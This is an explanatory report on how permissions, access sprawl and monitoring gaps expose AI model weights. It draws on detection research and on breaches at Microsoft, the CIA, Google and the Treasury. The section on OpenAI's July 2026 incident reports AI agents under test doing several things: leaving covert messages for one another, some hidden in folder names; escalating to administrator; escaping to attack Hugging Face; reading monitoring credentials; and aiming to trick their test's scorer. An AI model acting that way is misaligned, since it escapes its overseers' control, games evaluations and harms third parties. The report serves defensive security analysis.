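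Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, reports that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies missed CISA's deadline for securing their cloud services, even though they had written instructions. The DHS inspector general pointed out that CISA has no power to compel them. Missing the deadline does not mean that an agency exposed any files, and some agencies may have been nearly finished.

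### How detection tools work

To find settings that allow unintended access, a tool needs information about what access the owner intended, and the settings alone don't contain it. Shen sorts the research tools by where they get this information.

Data-mining tools infer it from existing permissions or access logs, on the assumption that most of them are correct. They look for rules of the form "whoever has S also has T" and measure how reliable each rule is:

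confidence = (records with both S and T) / (records with S)

Suppose twenty identities can read a folder at Brindle and nineteen of them belong to the training team. The rule "readers of this folder are on the training team" has a confidence of 19/20, or 95%, and the tool flags the twentieth reader. Such tools ignore rules based on too few records, to avoid flagging coincidences.

The method needs little human effort, but it works badly where many people already have access they don't need. In the earlier example, thirty people at Brindle could read the checkpoint store, but only six needed to. The rule "readers of the store are on a checkpoint project" then has a confidence of 20%, so the tool discards it and flags nobody. A setting that gives everyone access causes the same problem, because no reader stands out.

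An administrator using a verification tool formally states what a policy should guarantee, for example "only these eight identities can read the checkpoint store". The tool then either proves that the policy satisfies the statement or produces a counterexample. One such tool, Margrave, can also compare two versions of a policy and list the decisions that differ. Running this comparison before the change to HSIN-Intel would have shown every other user of the network moving from "refused" to "allowed". However, Margrave reads policies in a specialised language that few organisations use, and somebody has to write the formal statements and keep them up to date.

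Testing is closer to what an attacker does. The tool sends requests and compares the responses with the correct ones. For example, an ordinary employee's request for a checkpoint should be denied. To evaluate their tests, researchers deliberately introduce small errors into the policy and count how many of the faulty versions the tests detect. A person still has to confirm which responses are correct, and a fault that no test covers goes unnoticed. Requesting an unpublished draft without logging in would have been enough to reveal the fault in Anthropic's content store.

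Shen also helped to build P-DIFF, which infers access rules from logs and raises an alert when requests that the system used to refuse start to succeed. It uses only final outcomes, so it can cover a website, an application and a database together. At DHS, where unapproved users opened about 27 reports a day, it might have raised an alarm weeks earlier if the logs included past refusals. But P-DIFF can't detect excess access until somebody uses it. That delay is tolerable for a library of reports, where the first improper view reveals one document, but the first improper read of model weights may be enough to steal the whole model.

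None of these methods would easily have found Microsoft's link by examining the storage account's settings, because the link wasn't recorded there. Finding it took a search of published code. Settings also change constantly, so a clean result from any of these tools soon goes out of date.

### Whether these cases apply to weights

A developer might reply that website drafts, old workstation backups and unclassified reports are not its most valuable files. Companies usually keep weights under stricter rules, and Anthropic made this distinction when it said the exposed drafts did not involve its core infrastructure or AI systems. On this view, the leaks show only how organisations treat material they care less about.

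The objection is right about some of the causes. A website's content system exists to publish things, so a public default makes some sense there, but nobody has a good reason to choose one for a checkpoint store. The Anthropic case is therefore the weakest evidence about weights. Weights are also harder to steal because of their size. A visitor can learn a secret by reading one report on a screen, but a thief has to transfer the whole checkpoint. A gap that lets text queries through may have far too little bandwidth for that, since sending 2 TB at one megabit per second takes about six months.

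Other causes apply to model weights almost unchanged. An engineer with a stalled training run can widen a permission on an unfamiliar system, just as the DHS developer did. A researcher sharing a checkpoint with another team or an outside tester can create a link that gives access to too much, if the storage service offers such links. The Microsoft researchers were sharing model files when they created their link. Machines that hold weights also need network connections to do their work, so somebody has to write exceptions to allow them.

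The OpenAI case is the best evidence that stricter rules don't remove the problem. In August 2026, a month before the gap came to light, OpenAI wrote that it was raising security standards for its training environments, at great cost and with delays to its research. SecurityWeek reports that the company had redrawn its network boundaries so that compromising a single workload would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI still missed a gap despite this work. However, the incident involved a route out of a test environment, not access to stored weights, and a single case can't establish how often such gaps occur.

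Stricter rules also protect only the places where the developer applies them. Brindle stores its best checkpoint and that checkpoint's variants and copies in eighteen places. Suppose each place has a 2% chance per year, an invented figure, of a setting that exposes it. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁸, or about 30%. Cutting the main store's chance to 0.2% lowers the total only to 29%, because the other seventeen places are still at 2%. Cutting all eighteen to 0.2% lowers it to 3.5%. Real mistakes are often not independent, however. If Brindle sets up every store from the same template, it will have fewer incidents, but one wrong line in the template could expose all eighteen at once.

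## How separate permissions combine into administrator access

A developer can set up every store correctly and still let far more people reach its weights than it has approved. Brindle's list named eight permitted readers, but twenty-three identities could read the weights, including those with access through the scheduler or a saved key. Bigger companies have more of these indirect routes, and finding them requires a systematic method.

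### From 12 readers to 212

Suppose a developer much larger than Brindle approves 12 identities to read its best checkpoint: eleven researchers and one service account. The service account runs a nightly job that loads the checkpoint and tests it. Another 200 engineers can edit the job's code, because the company wants anyone who breaks a test to be able to fix it. The service account runs whatever code is in the job, so any of those engineers could edit it to read the checkpoint. In total, 212 identities can reach the weights. The list of approved readers correctly shows 12, so an auditor who checks only that list will miss the 200 engineers.

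Security engineers look for such routes with an access graph. Every identity and resource is a point on the graph, and an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A can also control or use B. Three kinds of arrow cover most cases:

- **Can act as:** an engineer can start jobs under a service account, or a member of a group gets the group's permissions.
- **Can change:** someone can edit the code, settings or permissions of a thing that runs as another identity.
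- **Can read the secret of:** someone can open a file, message or store that contains another identity's password or key.

Following the arrows from an identity gives its effective access, which software can work out in rounds. If *P*(x) is the set of permissions that x has, each round adds the permissions of everything one arrow away:

new *P*(x) = *P*(x) ∪ *P*(y), for every y that x has an arrow to

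The software repeats this until a round adds nothing. In the example, the nightly job can act as the service account, so the first round shows that the job can read the checkpoint. The engineers can change the job, so the second round shows that they can also read the checkpoint. The third round adds nobody, and the count stops at 212. If a help desk of fifteen people could reset the engineers' passwords, the third round would bring the count to 227.

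The graph also helps the company decide what to fix. If the company halves its approved readers to 6 but keeps the nightly job, 206 identities can still reach the weights. If it instead requires a second person to approve edits to the job, no engineer can reach the weights alone, and the number falls back to 12.

To see how much the extra 200 identities matter, suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over any given identity, and that these chances are independent. The chance that the attacker takes over at least one of 12 identities in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. For 212 identities it is about 88%. The 1% is invented, and the comparison somewhat overstates the risk from the engineers' accounts. An attacker who takes over one of them still has to discover that the job exists, and editing the job leaves a record that a colleague might notice. A developer should probably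 record both counts, along with how many steps each identity is from the weights.

In *TAC*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) went through the more than 14,000 operations in Amazon's cloud and found 219 ways permissions can spread, which fall into five groups. An identity can request more permissions for itself, get a delegate to grant them, join a group or role that has them, run code as another identity, or create new credentials for another identity. None of the four existing detection tools they examined fully covered even one of these groups. Hu and colleagues were presenting a rival tool and built the main benchmark for testing it, but the finding is plausible because some older tools rely on short lists of known techniques, in one case only 21.

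The average configuration in their benchmark has 137 entities (users, groups, roles and services) and 1,282 permissions, which they describe as close to the scale of a real company. A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time makes 1,282 decisions, but those permissions form about 821,000 pairs and 350 million sets of three, any of which could be the dangerous combination. Software skips most of these combinations by following only the arrows that exist, but a manager with a spreadsheet has no practical way to do this.

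Even a short path can do a lot of damage. In the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which Hu and colleagues adapt as a running example, an attacker exploited a server's overly broad role to take on another role that could read stored files. Those two steps exposed more than 100 million customer records.

### Microsoft's old test application

In late November 2023, hackers guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that didn't require a second proof of identity at login. The US and UK governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The account was in a test tenant, a separate directory of accounts and applications in Microsoft's cloud, and had no obvious connection to anything valuable.

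According to the technical account Microsoft (2024) published two months later, the hackers used the test account to take over an old test application with elevated access to the company's corporate systems. They created more applications and used the old one to give the new ones access to corporate mailboxes. They then read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. When it first disclosed the attack, Microsoft (2024) said that no vulnerability in its products or services had caused it. The hackers had guessed a password and otherwise used permissions that already existed.

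The application's permissions probably went well beyond email. Robbins (2024), in *Microsoft Breach*, retraced the path and concluded that the hackers had complete control of the corporate tenant. He reasons that an application can grant this kind of mailbox access to other applications only if it has one of a few extremely powerful permissions. The one he considers most likely would also have let the application grant itself any other application permission. Microsoft's account of the breach doesn't list the application's permissions, so this is an inference, though a well-supported one. Robbins recommends looking for such paths, and he co-created BloodHound, a tool for finding them.

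An administrator of the test tenant would have seen an unimportant account and an old application. An administrator of the corporate tenant could have found the same application there, but Microsoft's administration website made its importance hard to see. Robbins found that the site showed when an application had been given a permission, but not which permission it was or which tenant the application came from. To get either fact, an administrator had to open the browser's developer tools and search the raw data.

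Microsoft (2024) reported in March that the hackers were using secrets from the stolen emails to get into other systems, or to try to, and that they had reached some of the company's source code. In January it had found no evidence of access to source code. An emailed secret creates a "can read the secret of" arrow, which is the hardest kind to map because permission settings don't record that somebody once emailed a password to a colleague. A graph drawn from the settings alone will leave the arrow out.

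Microsoft said that its current rules would have required the extra login step if the same team had set up the test tenant in 2024, but nobody had applied those rules to the old one. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has shut down 1.4 million unused applications in its clean-up. Most were presumably harmless, but an administrator might well have thought the same about the old test application.

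### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and became administrators of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident was also a permissions failure, though most accounts focus on rogue AI or undiscovered software flaws. OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains more detail about internal access than AI developers usually publish.

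The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI ran inside its research environment. By design, many workloads used the same Artifactory credential. In May, agents in earlier training runs had started using that credential to leave notes for one another on the server, without exploiting a software flaw. The notes grew into a message board.

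On 26 June, agents combined the shared credential with a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and became administrators of the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and could see that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents kept using the server for another week, until the load brought it down on 4 July. Responders discovered that agents had administrator access only after the outage.

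OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents returned a day later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the rebuilt server let them create folders without logging in, so they wrote their messages in the folder names. Other flaws got them onto the internet, where they found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. Between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that studied the agents' behaviour, counted 1,200 agents on the message board, of which 700 took part in the attack.

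The worst day for OpenAI's own systems was 19 July. Earlier agents had left key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that was readable without logging in. That day, agents from a different unreleased model, in a separate test run, found the material and used it to make themselves new administrator credentials.

On the same day, agents took access tokens from a machine they had compromised and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secret store. The secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. By the end, agents were administrators of the cluster that supported OpenAI's test machines.

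The monitoring tool's credentials are the most worrying item on that list, because an intruder who has them might be able to interfere with the system meant to detect intruders. OpenAI doesn't describe the agents interfering with it, and the tool did raise the alert that started the final response. But the same credentials should not have given access to both the research systems' secrets and the monitoring tool's.

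### What OpenAI disclosed about the weights

OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards, and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July, they had shut down all known workloads using models from the internal model's family and locked down the weights. OpenAI then found another checkpoint from the family that had been getting little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. It also moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began changing their encryption keys.

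The late discovery is a rare public example of access sprawl in model weights. OpenAI had mobilised the whole company and knew exactly which model family it was looking for, but it still needed almost another week to deal with a checkpoint it had missed. A little-used copy is easy to miss because few people have any reason to mention it. If a developer doesn't know that a copy exists, the developer's access graph will omit it, and nobody can count who can reach it.

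OpenAI's report doesn't say whether the agents read, or could have read, any model's weights. It says the incident didn't affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but those categories don't include weights. It also doesn't list what most of the 956 secrets gave access to.

The weights may have been out of reach, because the compromised cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents' commands run, and such a machine doesn't need a copy of the model. OpenAI had to restrict the weights anyway to stop people running the model, so the lockdown isn't evidence of a theft. But a store with 956 secrets could easily have contained one that led to a checkpoint. As part of its response, OpenAI also promised to control access to weights further, which suggests that it saw room for improvement.

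The outside review doesn't settle the question. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so their analysis ends six days before agents read the secrets. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings, but those findings include nothing about weights.

METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. The agents did not appear to be seeking model weights, and an intruder who wanted a checkpoint would have used the same administrator access very differently.

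### Separating the flaws from the excess access

Excess access appears on an access graph as arrows that somebody granted, on purpose or by mistake. A software flaw adds an arrow that nobody granted, and the OpenAI incident required both kinds of arrow.

| Stage | What software flaws contributed | What existing access contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents build a message board, May | Nothing | A shared credential that let agents leave files for one another |
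| Agents take over the package server, 26 June | The step from ordinary user to administrator | The same credential in many workloads, so many agents could attempt that step |
| Another model regains control, 19 July | The original theft of the key | Key material that was readable without logging in |
| Agents read 956 secrets, 19 July | Probably part of the route into the machine | Tokens and credentials that opened a large store of secrets |

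Without the software flaws, the agents would still have had a message board, but they probably wouldn't have become administrators of anything. OpenAI is right to emphasize these flaws. It couldn't have patched the unreported ones in Artifactory, but a Linux flaw that agents exploited on 19 July was already public.

Excess access affected how many agents could start an attack and how much they gained from each success. In June, it gave many workloads the same starting point. In July, it exposed 956 secrets through one compromised machine. A shared credential also makes it harder to trace an attack to one workload.

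The July rebuild is good evidence that closing a single route doesn't stop attackers this capable. OpenAI removed the shared credential but left other routes open, including folders that agents could create without logging in, and the agents returned within days. The rebuild is only weak evidence that limiting access is pointless, because it didn't test what would have happened if the server had accepted no anonymous requests and a stolen token had opened only five secrets.

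A developer also has more control over access than over software flaws. It can't know which of its programs contain an undiscovered flaw, but it can assume that some do and limit in advance what a compromised machine can reach, for example with compartments and short-lived credentials. Perfect patching would not have stopped the hackers in the Microsoft case, because they didn't need a flaw.

### What AI agents change

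AI agents add identities to the graph and often start with too many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes agents that act on a user's behalf from agents that have their own identity. Both arrangements cause problems, for different reasons.

An agent that acts for a user typically inherits whatever that user can do. In the paper's example from GitHub, the code-hosting service, a user connects an agent with an older type of access token that covers repositories. The agent gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them on every repository the user can access, even if the user only wanted help with a single file. At Brindle, an agent working for Tomas would inherit all the access he had collected in three years, including what he had forgotten about.

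Amazon had an incident of this kind in December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* cites a Financial Times report that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, fix a problem without supervision, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper's sources said AI tools had the same permissions as human workers. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual changes. Its spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that the outage affected only a service for tracking cloud costs. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production systems.

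Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But people leave most of their excess permissions unused, often for years, and agents may be more likely to use theirs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 of them chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. A permission that Tomas hasn't used in three years may become harmful once he hands his work to an agent.

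Agents with their own identities create a different problem, because many people may be able to give them instructions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical company-wide coding assistant that works with the company's credentials. A developer who isn't allowed to open a repository can ask the assistant to fetch its contents. Similarly, if Brindle's storage agent can read checkpoints and accepts requests from all sixty staff, all sixty have an arrow to the weights on the graph, unless something checks each requester's own permissions first.

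*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with the authority to approve access requests can open a resource to others without having access itself. A review that lists who can read the weights would miss this agent. The paper adds that what one agent can access may depend on which other agents it can influence, as happened on OpenAI's message board, where agents passed credentials to one another.

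Agents can also search for dangerous combinations of permissions much faster than people. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents went from running code in a single program to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's log, the agents read the 956 secrets two hours and forty minutes after the first alert, and responders began stopping the test runs almost three hours after that. Quarterly permission reviews can't keep up with an attacker working at that speed.

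Defenders can run the same search. Microsoft has built a group of AI agents that examine a cloud service's code, identities, network and running state together to find weaknesses that only matter in combination. Its engineers confirmed more than 90% of the findings, which suggests the system raises few false alarms. That figure doesn't measure how many paths the system missed, and an attacker needs only one. OpenAI used its own models to look for vulnerabilities after the July incident and is developing tools to run such tests regularly.

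Once a path is found, someone still has to remove it, and it may not be clear whose job that is. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined frontier developers' published safety frameworks and related public documents. They found that these describe controls such as sandboxes and access checks in detail but don't name an owner for the access policy behind them. They also noted that code reviewers assess each change separately, without considering the combined effect. They acknowledge that developers may well have a policy owner internally. If they don't, the 200 engineers who can edit the nightly job will probably keep their access, because each of them can give a good reason for having it.

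## Access that is logged but not watched

Even a developer that has closed every unintended route to its weights has to leave some people and programs with access, and any of them could misuse it. The developer then depends on noticing misuse in time. Brindle logged the Sunday copy of its checkpoint but didn't notice it, because the alert went to someone who had left the company.

Monitoring stops a theft only if the system records the access, the record survives, a person or program examines it, and somebody with the authority to act responds. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four work about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the developer examines only a tenth of its records, the figure falls to about 7%, and recording every access would raise it only to about 8%.

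Companies often spend money on logging because they can buy it. The judgement to act on an alert is harder to buy, and OpenAI's staff lacked it when they let the test run continue after the alert of 27 June 2026.

### A loss the CIA didn't notice for a year

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing material about the CIA's hacking tools. A CIA task force concluded that an employee had stolen the material in the spring of 2016, and that the agency didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. Part of the task force's report came out in a court case, and Senator Ron Wyden (2020) attached it to a letter about weak security at intelligence agencies.

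The tools were on a software development network whose users shared administrator passwords. Most of the sensitive tools weren't in separate compartments, old data stayed available indefinitely, and the network had no effective controls on portable drives. It also had no monitoring of user activity and no robust way to audit its servers.

Even if the CIA had kept good records, shared passwords would have made them less useful. If six people know an administrator's password and a log shows that the administrator's account copied a folder at two in the morning, investigators have six suspects. Any of the six who sees the entry will probably assume that one of the others had a reason to copy the folder.

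Without good records, the task force could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. That is equivalent to between about a tenth of one of Brindle's 2-terabyte checkpoints and seventeen full checkpoints. The task force said that if a hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

The network had passed its security certification and met all the agency's requirements at the time. The CIA monitored its main office network, but the teams that built and ran specialised systems had largely set their own rules, citing the need for functionality and speed. No single officer had the power to make sure every system was secure. An AI developer could easily end up in the same position if it watches office laptops closely but leaves the security of its research clusters to the researchers.

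The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the final versions of the tools. That folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. The task force was partly guessing from what WikiLeaks had not published, but its reasoning supports RAND's argument that large files are easier to defend.

### Linwei Ding's uploads

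Google had far better records than the CIA, but it didn't examine the important ones in time. Linwei Ding, a software engineer hired in 2019, had access to confidential material about the company's AI supercomputers. TechSpot reports that he moved more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, and the software that makes the chips work together. The trade secrets in the case were about this infrastructure, not model weights.

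According to the March 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A tool that recognises confidential files by their names or exact contents would have missed the PDFs because they were new files.

The indictment says Google detected another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of another company. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, about nineteen months after they began.

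Google may have had fewer chances to catch him than he made uploads. If a tool has an independent 5% chance of spotting each upload and a thief makes fifty, the chance of spotting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if one trick defeats the tool every time, the tool is no more likely to catch a thief who makes fifty uploads than one who makes a single upload.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jurors took three hours to reach a verdict. The maximum sentence is 15 years for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count, according to Axios' *Ex-Google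 engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Old logs can help a company work out what it lost and prosecutors prove a case, even if nobody read them in time to prevent the theft.

### Write access to the US Treasury's payments

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service handles most federal payments, worth more than $6 trillion in fiscal year 2025. In early 2025, it gave two Treasury employees access to its payment systems. Both were on the Treasury's team for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House programme to modernise government technology and cut costs.

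One of the employees was supposed to have read-only access to the data, but the bureau mistakenly let him change it in one system, which agencies use to request and certify payments. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) explains that the requester had amended the access request several times and the administrator misread what had been approved. Bureau staff corrected the setting the next day, and GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed anything.

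The public account of this mistake took more than a year to settle. Zero Day's *Court Documents Shed New Light on DOGE Access and Activity* reports that government statements at first denied that the employee had any such access. A Treasury official then acknowledged it in a court filing that dated the mistake to 5 February 2025 and the correction to the following day, according to The Record's *Treasury was ‘fully aware of the risks’ posed by DOGE access*. GAO and the department's inspector general later dated the mistake to 31 January and the correction to 1 February. The audits are probably right, since GAO compared the access requests with the accounts and their logs, and nobody could have revised the dates if those records had not survived.

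The auditors disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026) did not count it as a finding, because the employee first opened the system on 5 February, four days after the correction. GAO recommended a fix because the bureau had no process for checking that the access it granted matched the access it had approved. GAO has the stronger argument. Although the bureau corrected this mistake quickly, the next person given the wrong access might log in on the first day.

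The same employee sent payment information out of the bureau, and monitoring missed it. On 30 January, he emailed two DOGE staff at another agency a spreadsheet with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts they had been paid. According to the inspector general, he had put a password on the file but had not properly encrypted it or asked for the approval he needed. The bureau had software to catch such emails and staff who read a daily report of emails containing personal information. But it had set up the software mainly to catch emails sent outside the federal government, and the daily report left out emails to other agencies. Officials found the email only when they examined the employee's laptop after he had resigned.

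GAO nevertheless gave the bureau full marks for collecting logs and for reviewing them regularly. Both ratings can be fair, because staff did review the payment systems' logs, but the spreadsheet left by email. A developer could make the same mistake by reviewing every read of its checkpoint store but not monitoring what happens to a checkpoint after a test machine loads it.

The second employee's access left an even larger gap. He had no account, so he asked staff to open the systems and show him what he wanted. The bureau cannot list everything he looked at, because the logs show only the accounts of the staff who helped him. *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025) adds that the first employee's updates to him may occasionally have included screenshots of payment data. AI agents can create the same gap. If Tomas asks Brindle's storage agent to fetch a checkpoint and the log records only the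 agent, nobody reading the log will know that Tomas has it.

GAO reviewed six agencies but could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access or whether staff had followed security rules, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*. Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. Some of the missing records may well exist, but an examiner can't use them unless the agencies provide them.

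### Warnings about Jack Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He needed access to top-secret networks to keep them running, but he didn't need to read the intelligence on them. The FBI believes he began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, around February 2022. Agents arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

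His colleagues had noticed him repeatedly. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) describes four incidents:

- **July or August 2022:** someone saw him viewing intelligence and told his supervisor, who made no written record.
- **15 September 2022:** a colleague saw him copying from intelligence reports onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it.
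- **25 October 2022:** at a briefing, he asked very detailed questions and tried to answer others with what seemed to be top-secret information. His superiors ordered him to stop his research.
- **30 January 2023:** a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again.

Supervisors wrote memos about the last three incidents, and people had read them. But three people who knew they had to report such incidents to security officials deliberately withheld the full details. Members of the unit feared that the officials might "overreact". After the January incident, security officials received a much milder account, without the memos. The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of the three would probably have ended the leaks several months earlier. The Air National Guard later took action against 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack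 Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

Better software would have helped in some places. Nobody monitored what staff printed, and people on the night shift could work alone for hours. The Air Force also had a central office for spotting insider threats, but the unit's warnings did not reach it in time. But an automated alert sent to the same three supervisors might easily have led only to another memo.

Some of Teixeira's colleagues also thought that anyone with a clearance and an account was entitled to read whatever they could find on the network. This misunderstanding makes excess permissions harder to catch. If Brindle's researchers assume that anyone who can open the checkpoint store is supposed to have access, they won't report a colleague who has no reason to use it.

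### A thousand false alarms for each real one

Software can examine every access without the fatigue or concern for a colleague's career that can affect human reviewers. But bad accesses are so rare that even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Let *p* be the share of accesses that are bad, *d* the chance that the detector flags a bad access, and *f* the chance that it flags an innocent one. Then:

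false alerts per true alert = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*d* × *p*)

Suppose one access in 100,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90% of bad accesses and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. Out of 100,000 accesses, it flags about 1,000 innocent ones and, on average, 0.9 bad ones. There are then roughly 1,100 false alerts for each true one, so less than 0.1% of alerts are real.

Catching more bad accesses barely reduces the proportion of false alerts. A detector that caught every bad access would still produce 1,000 false alerts for each true one. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would lower the ratio to about 11 to 1, but that is hard to achieve in research, where people often do unusual things for good reasons.

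An analyst who has closed a thousand false alerts in a row will expect the next one to be false and will probably spend less time on it. Microsoft's scanner found the link that exposed 38 TB of data, but Microsoft dismissed the finding as a false alarm.

Organisations that can't keep up with reviews tend to review less. The Treasury bureau set its software to ignore email between agencies because its staff send so much payment information every day. Treasury lawyers told GAO that reviewing every email that sends unencrypted payment information to other agencies would be infeasible. That may be true of manual review, but GAO also gave automatic blocking as an option, and the bureau has agreed to add controls.

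### When the weights are read fifty times a day

A developer can also reduce the number of accesses to examine. Suppose staff and programs at a large developer read its checkpoint files 10,000 times a day. The developer then makes an interface the only way to read the weights, and staff and programs use it 50 times a day. The detector is the same as before, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to check each alert.

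| | Direct file access | Interface only |
|---|---|---|
| Reads per day | 10,000 | 50 |
| False alerts per day | 100 | 0.5 |
| Analysts' time per day | 25 hours | 7.5 minutes |
| False alerts per true alert, with one bad read every ten days | about 1,100 | about 5.5 |
| False alerts per true alert, with one bad read a year | about 40,000 | about 200 |

The earlier example assumed that one read in 100,000 is bad, which at 10,000 reads a day means one bad read every ten days. That would be disastrous for any real company. One bad read a year is more plausible. At that rate, 200 false alerts for each true one would mean about one alert every two days, so an analyst could spend a whole morning on each, phone the person responsible and ask to see the experiment.

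The developer could even do without the detector and have a person check all 50 reads, which at five minutes each would take a little over four hours a day. That person would see the 10% of bad reads that the detector fails to flag, but would also miss some bad reads.

These savings depend on the interface being the only way to read the files. If 200 engineers can still edit a job that reads them directly, a thief can use that job without appearing among the 50 reads. A thief with a legitimate reason to use the interface may also look exactly like every other user, in which case neither the analyst nor the detector will help much.

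### The case against watching staff closely

Many employees dislike monitoring, and they have some good reasons. The simplest is that it takes up people's time. In the example, direct file access produces enough false alerts to occupy more than three full-time analysts, and every alert they follow up interrupts somebody who has probably done nothing wrong.

Heavy monitoring can also damage trust in ways that make security worse. Talented researchers can leave for other jobs, and those who stay may move their work to systems with less monitoring or none. The CIA task force blamed the slow spread of monitoring partly on "cultural resistance". It also complained of "shadow IT", systems that teams ran outside the central technology department's control.

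The most serious objection is that monitoring discourages dissent. Employees of an AI company may be the first to learn that it is cutting corners on safety. They are less likely to tell a board member, a regulator or even one another if their managers can search their messages and see which documents they opened. In testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, a witness alleged that the CIA had monitored the communications and computer activity of people doing oversight work, in retaliation for that work. This is only one side's account, but fear of retaliation can keep employees quiet even without proof that it has happened.

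A developer can address much of the concern about privacy and whistleblowing by examining every read of a checkpoint and leaving private messages alone. An employee who wants to warn a regulator about a dangerous model may need test results, emails or meeting notes, but hardly ever needs 2 TB of parameters, so monitoring the weights doesn't make it much harder to raise concerns. Many reads also come from service accounts, such as those used by backup programs, and reviewing these doesn't affect anyone's privacy.

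The company should also limit what its monitors can do. It can tell staff exactly what it records, deny their managers access to the logs, and require a written reason for each search of one person's activity. Someone outside the security team should review those searches. These rules protect the company as well as its staff, because an account that can read everyone's logs is very useful to an intruder.

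The Teixeira case suggests that the response matters as much as the monitoring. His colleagues held back information partly because they expected security officials to overreact. If the company usually responds to an odd access by asking a polite question and recording the answer, people have less reason to protect each other. The company still has to check the answer, since Ding gave an investigator an innocent explanation.

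The problem remains for documents. Ding took confidential pages to help a rival business, and an employee with a safety concern might copy similar pages for a regulator. Software that catches theft like Ding's will often catch that employee too. A developer that wants both security and internal criticism will probably have to monitor documents less strictly than weights, and give staff a way to report concerns without copying anything.

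## Access held by contractors, vendors and outside testers

Brindle knows when its employee Tomas changes teams, owns the laptop he works on, and logs what he opens. It knows much less about people whose personnel records are kept by other companies, such as a contractor's employee who tests models from home or the technicians at the cloud company that rents machines to Brindle.

Developers let outsiders in because they need labour, computing power, customers and independent tests. The usual arrangements divide control in different ways, though a contract can always do it differently:

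| Outside party | What it can do | Who sets permissions | Who sees the logs | Who removes access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's staff | Use models and internal tools through accounts | The developer, for people the contractor picks | Mostly the developer | The developer, if the contractor reports that someone has left |
| Cloud host | Run the machines that hold the weights | The developer for its own accounts, the host for the host's staff | Each sees its own | Each removes its own |
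| Partner with a hosted copy | Use a model that the developer or a cloud host runs for it | The developer admits the company, which admits its employees | The developer sees requests, the partner knows who sent them | The partner for one employee, the developer for the whole company |
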